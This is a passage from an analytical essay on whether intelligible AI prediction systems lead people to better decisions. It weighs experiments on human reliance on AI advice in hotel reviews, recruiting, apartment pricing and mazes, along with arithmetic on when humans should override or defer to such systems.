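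A suitable experiment would use many systems trained in the ordinary way, along with results from later years and other hospitals that the organisers kept secret. Planted faults would be a poor substitute for accidental ones, because they may be easier or harder to see. One team would get a fixed budget to study the systems' workings. Another team, without access to the workings, would get the same budget to collect new cases and run tests. Each team would then estimate how likely each system was to fall below a given accuracy at each new hospital. The organisers would score these probabilities against the actual results, so a team that predicted failure for every system would score badly.

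A third team that could split its budget between the two methods would show whether they work better together, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues. The organisers should also report results separately for readable models and black boxes, and for tasks whose outcomes arrive in days and those whose outcomes take years. Inspection is most likely to win when the model is readable and the outcomes are slow to arrive. If the testing team won even there, someone who cared only about accuracy could stop asking for intelligibility and spend the money on more cases.

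## What intelligibility does to decisions made with predictions

In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the decision after seeing a system's prediction, so the system's accuracy alone doesn't determine how many decisions will be right. Buijsman uses this to argue for intelligibility. He grants that outcomes are what matter, but points out that people often reject good predictions and accept bad ones. If explanations helped them tell the two apart, someone who cares only about correct decisions would have a reason to want an intelligible system, perhaps even if it were slightly less accurate.

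Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In the formula for decision accuracy, *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *c*, this means that *f* (the share of correct predictions that people follow) and *c* (the share of wrong ones that they override) are both high. A hospital could easily raise *f* alone by ordering its doctors to obey the system.

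Buijsman's argument therefore works only if people waste much of a system's accuracy and intelligibility reduces that waste. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second.

### How people use accurate advice

Buijsman's leading example is the hotel-review experiment, in which people did slightly worse after seeing an accurate system's answers than they had alone. Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023) report in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that their system got 86 percent of reviews right overall, but they chose the 16 reviews shown to each participant so that it got eight right and eight wrong. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50 percent, so the result doesn't show people failing to benefit from accurate advice.

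Participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. They judged each review, saw the system's answer and could then change their minds. They kept their answer 72 percent of the time when they had been right and the system wrong, and 70 percent of the time when they had been wrong and the system right.

These rates allow a rough estimate for ordinary reviews. The estimate assumes that people's first answers are right 55.5 percent of the time whether or not the system is right, and that they keep any answer the system agrees with. Out of 100 reviews, the system gets 14 wrong, and people correct about 6 of those. They also reject about 27 of the 86 answers it gets right. They end up with about 65 correct answers, 9 more than they would get alone and 21 fewer than the system would get without them.

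Telling people how accurate a system is may not change their behaviour much. Buijsman describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a system 81 percent of the time when told it was 95 percent accurate, and 75 percent when told it was 60 percent accurate.

Professionals also fail to make full use of accurate predictions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and the others received recommendations from one of three systems, whose accuracy he described to them.

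| Help the recruiters received | System's own accuracy (percent) | Recruiters' estimated accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3 |
| Weaker system | 75 | 75.4 |
| Better system | 85 | 74.4 |
| Perfect system | 100 | 84.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did worse with the better of the two imperfect systems. However, the one-point difference in right-or-wrong decisions could easily be due to chance. The difference was borderline significant only on a score that also counted how confident the recruiters were. The difference in effort was clearer. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without a system, about 30 with the weaker system, and slightly under 20 with the better one.

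He explains this with a mathematical model in which checking an application takes effort, so a recruiter does it only when the system's signal leaves enough doubt. A more accurate system leaves less doubt, so the recruiter checks less often and misses mistakes that a careful check would have caught. The model assumes that a careful recruiter is always right, but the recruiters who worked alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

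Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues instead from the same numbers that an employer who wants accurate selections should take the recruiters out of the task, because with a system that was 85 percent accurate, their decisions were only about 74 percent accurate. Even the recruiters with the perfect system, who knew that it was almost never wrong, rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations. Collins also doubts that the main result would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the systems differed in wording as well as in stated accuracy. None of the systems gave reasons, so the experiment measures how much accuracy is lost when people make the decision, but it can't show that intelligibility would reduce the loss.

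In other settings people defer too much. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People who chose to consult a chatbot followed more than 90 percent of its correct advice and about 80 percent of its wrong advice. The hotel-review participants erred the other way, by relying too much on their own judgement, but in both cases it made little difference whether the advice was right.

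People can also get into the habit of deferring to a system. Buijsman describes a 2024 experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which a chatbot helped people with reasoning puzzles, giving some only the answer and others an explanation as well. Those who saw only answers relied on it more. When its answers got worse, they went on relying on it as before, and the people who had relied on it most did worst. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that this reliance left people less able to notice even obvious errors. This matters to a buyer who wants only accuracy, because systems often get worse as conditions change. But an explanation of a puzzle's answer is a worked solution, which people can check without knowing how the chatbot produced it.

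### Do explanations help people judge a prediction?

Most experiments have tested explanations that show which inputs most influenced a prediction. Schemmer and colleagues gave a second group the same advice with the influential words highlighted. This group switched to correct advice 39 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent without highlights, and was about as good at resisting wrong advice. Its accuracy rose from 53.9 to 56.3 percent after advice, while the other group's fell. The highlights seem to have helped people a little in telling correct advice from wrong. By the same rough estimate as before, they would raise accuracy on ordinary reviews from about 65 to 67 percent, still far below the system's 86 percent.

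Other results are less encouraging. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between the decisions of people who saw explanations and those who saw only predictions. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), rankings of input features rarely help people rely on a system appropriately or do better than the system alone, and many studies have found that explanations make reliance worse. In an experiment described in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 people solved traffic-route problems, and the system that gave reasons for its recommendations led to more complacent behaviour than the one that did not.

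Explanations can also improve decisions without improving people's judgement. In a November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make people better at telling right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

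Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose explanations make people follow all advice more often, by *d* percentage points, whether it is right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, decision accuracy changes by

*d* × *a* − *d* × (1 − *a*) = *d* × (2*a* − 1).

If the system is right 80 percent of the time and *d* is 5 points, accuracy rises by 3 points. Anything that makes people follow the system more often, even an invented explanation, will raise accuracy as long as the system is right more than half the time. A buyer who wants only accuracy would gain more by having people follow the system every time.

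Facts about a system's performance may help people more than an explanation of its predictions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier experiment with hotel reviews and finds that stating the system's accuracy did more than heat maps to help people judge when to rely on it. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that this help has limits, but developers can report accuracy for any black box.

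Buijsman argues that the disappointing experiments show little about what real understanding would do, because the explanations failed to make people understand the system. People who saw rankings of inputs were no better at predicting what it would do with a new case. His reply is fair for rankings and heat maps, but it doesn't work for an experiment in which people demonstrably did understand the model.

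### A readable model whose mistakes were harder to see

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a simple formula that added up weighted features. The formula used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see the weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

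Participants who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it by Buijsman's own test. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following them more closely would have made them more accurate. People with a model were more accurate than people without one, and the model on its own was more accurate than both.

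The researchers also included two odd apartments with one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The formula added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions were far too high. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't, even though the 350,000-dollar figure could have alerted them to the mistake. On the one with two bathrooms, their estimates of the actual selling price were worse than those of people who couldn't see the formula.

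Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they had heard of the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared among participants who saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual.

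Both remedies can also be used with black boxes. A hospital can ask doctors for their own view before showing them a prediction, and a program can flag unusual patients without anyone reading the model. Still, intelligibility helped the researchers in this experiment. They could see the weight on bathrooms, so they knew which apartments the model would misprice. They had time to study the formula and look for errors, but it hindered the people who had to price one apartment after another.

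The participants were members of the public working for a small fixed payment. Doctors know more about patients than most people know about Manhattan property, and they might make better use of a readable model. That is a reason to repeat the experiment with doctors, but the result so far counts against assuming that people make better decisions with a model they understand.

### Explanations that make a prediction easy to check

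*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest success for explanations. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated system suggested an exit that was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the system's proposed route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

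In small and medium mazes, seeing the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and made more accurate decisions. Another group then received the same route in words ("left, up, right") and did no better than people given no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the results by arguing that people check a suggestion when checking is worth the effort. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so an explanation saves little work. A large maze is tiring to solve, but if the suggested path is drawn as a line, anyone can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a list of directions is nearly as tiring as solving the maze.

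The drawn route is an unusual explanation because it proves the answer. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct, however the system found it. A mortality scorecard can't prove its prediction this way, because a doctor can verify that the points add up to 46 but not whether this patient will be among the 8.6 percent who die. Explanations that prove the answer are therefore more promising for questions whose answers can already be checked, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, than for forecasts.

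Buijsman also cites a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues, who gave people partial explanations and left them to do some of the reasoning. This also reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and improved performance. The two studies support the claim that people catch more errors when a designer has made the errors easy to catch, which is narrower than Buijsman's conclusion that good explanations would help more widely.

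Making people think harder has had mixed results. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that forced people to engage with the problem, for example by making them wait before seeing the system's explanation. This made them less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) singles out an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The researchers tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after relying on the system inappropriately.

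### Overriding a better predictor

Dell'Acqua traces the study of people who reject superior formulas to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical with statistical prediction in a 1954 book. According to Collins, the usual finding since then is that people predict better when given a good formula, but still do worse than the formula alone because they depart from it in the wrong cases.

Intelligibility could make this worse by giving people more to object to. A doctor who thinks a scorecard gives too few points for kidney failure may override it whenever a patient's kidneys are failing. That may be a mistake even if the doctor is right about the flaw. Suppose the card is right for 90 percent of patients overall but only 70 percent of those with kidney failure. On a yes-or-no question, reversing its predictions for 100 patients with kidney failure would fix 30 errors and create 70.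 An override improves accuracy only when the card is more likely to be wrong than right about that patient, and knowing that the card has a weakness rarely establishes that.

The evidence that readability makes people override predictions more is mixed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that, on ordinary apartments, people who could see all eight weights departed further from the model's predictions than the other groups did and made less accurate estimates. The researchers suspect information overload, so these people may not have been reacting to flaws they saw in the formula. People who saw the two-feature formula departed from its predictions no more than people with an eight-feature black box departed from theirs. On the oddest apartment, people who saw either formula overrode it less than people who saw no formula overrode their model. Recruiters overrode Dell'Acqua's perfect system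 even though they had no explanation to criticise, so people seem capable of distrusting a better predictor whether or not they can read it.

Doctors might also refuse to use a black box at all. Hatherley and colleagues argue that this could justify choosing a less accurate system that doctors are willing to use, even if their preference is only a prejudice. Suppose doctors are right 80 percent of the time on their own and always follow a system when they consult one. If they consult a 92-percent-accurate black box for half their patients, they will be right 86 percent of the time. If they consult an 88-percent-accurate scorecard for nine patients in ten, they will be right 87.2 percent of the time. Good results might overcome the doctors' reluctance to use the black box, and the scorecard would then lose its advantage.

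### When applicants learn the rule

Publishing a rule can also lower its accuracy, as with the university rankings that reward sports halls, and the loss can be large. Suppose an employer selects applicants who list a certain course on their CVs. Of 100 applicants, 50 are suitable. The course is listed by 40 of the suitable applicants and 10 of the unsuitable ones, so the rule is right about 80 people. Once applicants learn the rule, the other 10 suitable ones add the course to their CVs, and so do 30 of the unsuitable ones, whether or not they have taken it. The employer now selects all 50 suitable applicants but also 40 unsuitable ones, so the rule is right about only 60 people.

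This is a reason to keep a rule from applicants, but not a reason to use a model that nobody can read, because the employer's staff could study the rule in private. A black box doesn't guarantee secrecy. Dell'Acqua mentions Jobscan, a website that checks CVs to help applicants get past automated screening. The company says it researched the leading screening systems and built its checker on their common patterns. Applicants can exploit such patterns without knowing how any of the systems work.

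How much accuracy an employer loses by disclosing how its hiring system works depends on what the system measures. Applicants can add a keyword in seconds, but they can't easily fake a score on a supervised mathematics test, and those who study for the test get better at mathematics. Disclosure doesn't reduce accuracy in this way for a mortality scorecard or a hurricane forecast, because patients have little reason to give false information and publishing a forecast doesn't affect the hurricane.

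### Correcting mistakes and changing the system's role

Buijsman's second argument is that organisations also improve outcomes after the first decision, by letting people contest decisions and by finding out why mistakes happened. If a hospital gets 1,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong and its review process catches 200 of those mistakes in time, 92 percent of its decisions end up correct instead of 90. Anything that helps people find those mistakes is useful to someone who wants only correct decisions.

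A list of the inputs is often enough for someone to object to a decision, since a patient can point out that a record is wrong or out of date. Buijsman thinks that objections to the reasoning itself require an explanation. Henin and Le Métayer propose letting people suggest a different rule and have it tested against the system's own. Buijsman replies that with an opaque system nobody knows exactly where the current rule draws the line, so it would be unclear why the alternative was better or what to change.

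The lack of an explanation is less of a problem for a buyer who cares only about accuracy than Buijsman suggests. If an alternative rule makes fewer errors on a large set of new cases, the buyer can adopt it without knowing why it does better. An explanation matters more when there are too few cases to show which rule is more accurate. Buijsman wonders whether hoping for targeted repairs is partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change a neural network other than retraining it. Some researchers can now alter particular parts of a network and change its behaviour, though not always in the way they intended.

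He concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based objection to choosing it over a less accurate process that people can explain. He expects such cases to be uncommon where people must either accept the system's answer or actively disagree with it, so he proposes giving AI systems other roles.

One system he describes suggests possible diagnoses and further tests for patients who may have sepsis, and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Another, at a health insurer, automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines the rest without seeing any recommendation, so a person can explain every rejection. In Dembrower and colleagues' Swedish study of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram independently, and a woman went for further tests if either raised a concern.

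The last design can improve detection without anyone having to judge the system's advice, because the radiologist and the system make different mistakes. If each misses 25 cancers in 100, and their misses are unrelated, only about 6 will be missed by both. In practice the gain will be smaller because some tumours are hard for both to detect, and some of the women whom only one of them flags won't have cancer.

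Buijsman presents these roles as a way to satisfy the demand for explainable decisions while using opaque systems. They also weaken his case that someone who cares only about outcomes needs intelligibility, because if a hospital can avoid bad reliance by changing who sees what and when, it can keep using an opaque system.

### When to leave the decision to the system

A person who can override a system raises accuracy only by correcting more of its errors than they introduce:

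(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × (1 − *f*).

This becomes very demanding as systems improve. Suppose a person catches half of a system's errors, which is better than people managed in most of these experiments. The table shows what share of the system's correct predictions that person can reject before the system would do better alone.

| System's accuracy (percent) | Correct predictions a person can afford to reject (percent) |
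|---|---|
| 60 | 33 |
| 75 | 17 |
| 90 | 5.6 |
| 98 | 1.0 |

Someone who wants only correct decisions should choose a less accurate but intelligible model if understanding it improves people's judgement enough. Suppose a black box is right 90 percent of the time, and doctors follow 90 percent of its correct predictions and override 30 percent of its wrong ones. The doctors will be right 84 percent of the time. If a readable model is right only 88 percent of the time, but doctors follow 95 percent of its correct predictions and override 60 percent of its wrong ones, they will be right 90.8 percent of the time, which is more often than the black box on its own.

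No experiment described here found an improvement that large for a forecast. If readability only raised the share of correct predictions that doctors follow to 92 percent, doctors would be right 84.6 percent of the time. That is slightly better than doctors with the black box and much worse than the black box alone. So the value of a small improvement depends on whether the hospital can remove the doctor from the decision. If the law or patients require a doctor to decide, the readable model gives the better result.

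Intelligibility is most likely to improve decisions by a large amount when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with the drawn routes, or when the person has information that the system lacks, such as a drug missing from the patient's file. The person also needs time and a reason to check.

Removing the person is likely to do more good when the system is far more accurate than people are, the cases resemble those it was right about before, and nobody involved has extra information. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were close to this situation because they had the same kind of records as the system and were much worse at reading them. But before removing them, the employer would need to see results from the system acting alone. A hospital that only compared past predictions with its doctors' decisions in the pneumonia records could have concluded that the doctors were unnecessary.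 If it had then removed them, patients with asthma would have lost the intensive care that had made their low risk estimates accurate.
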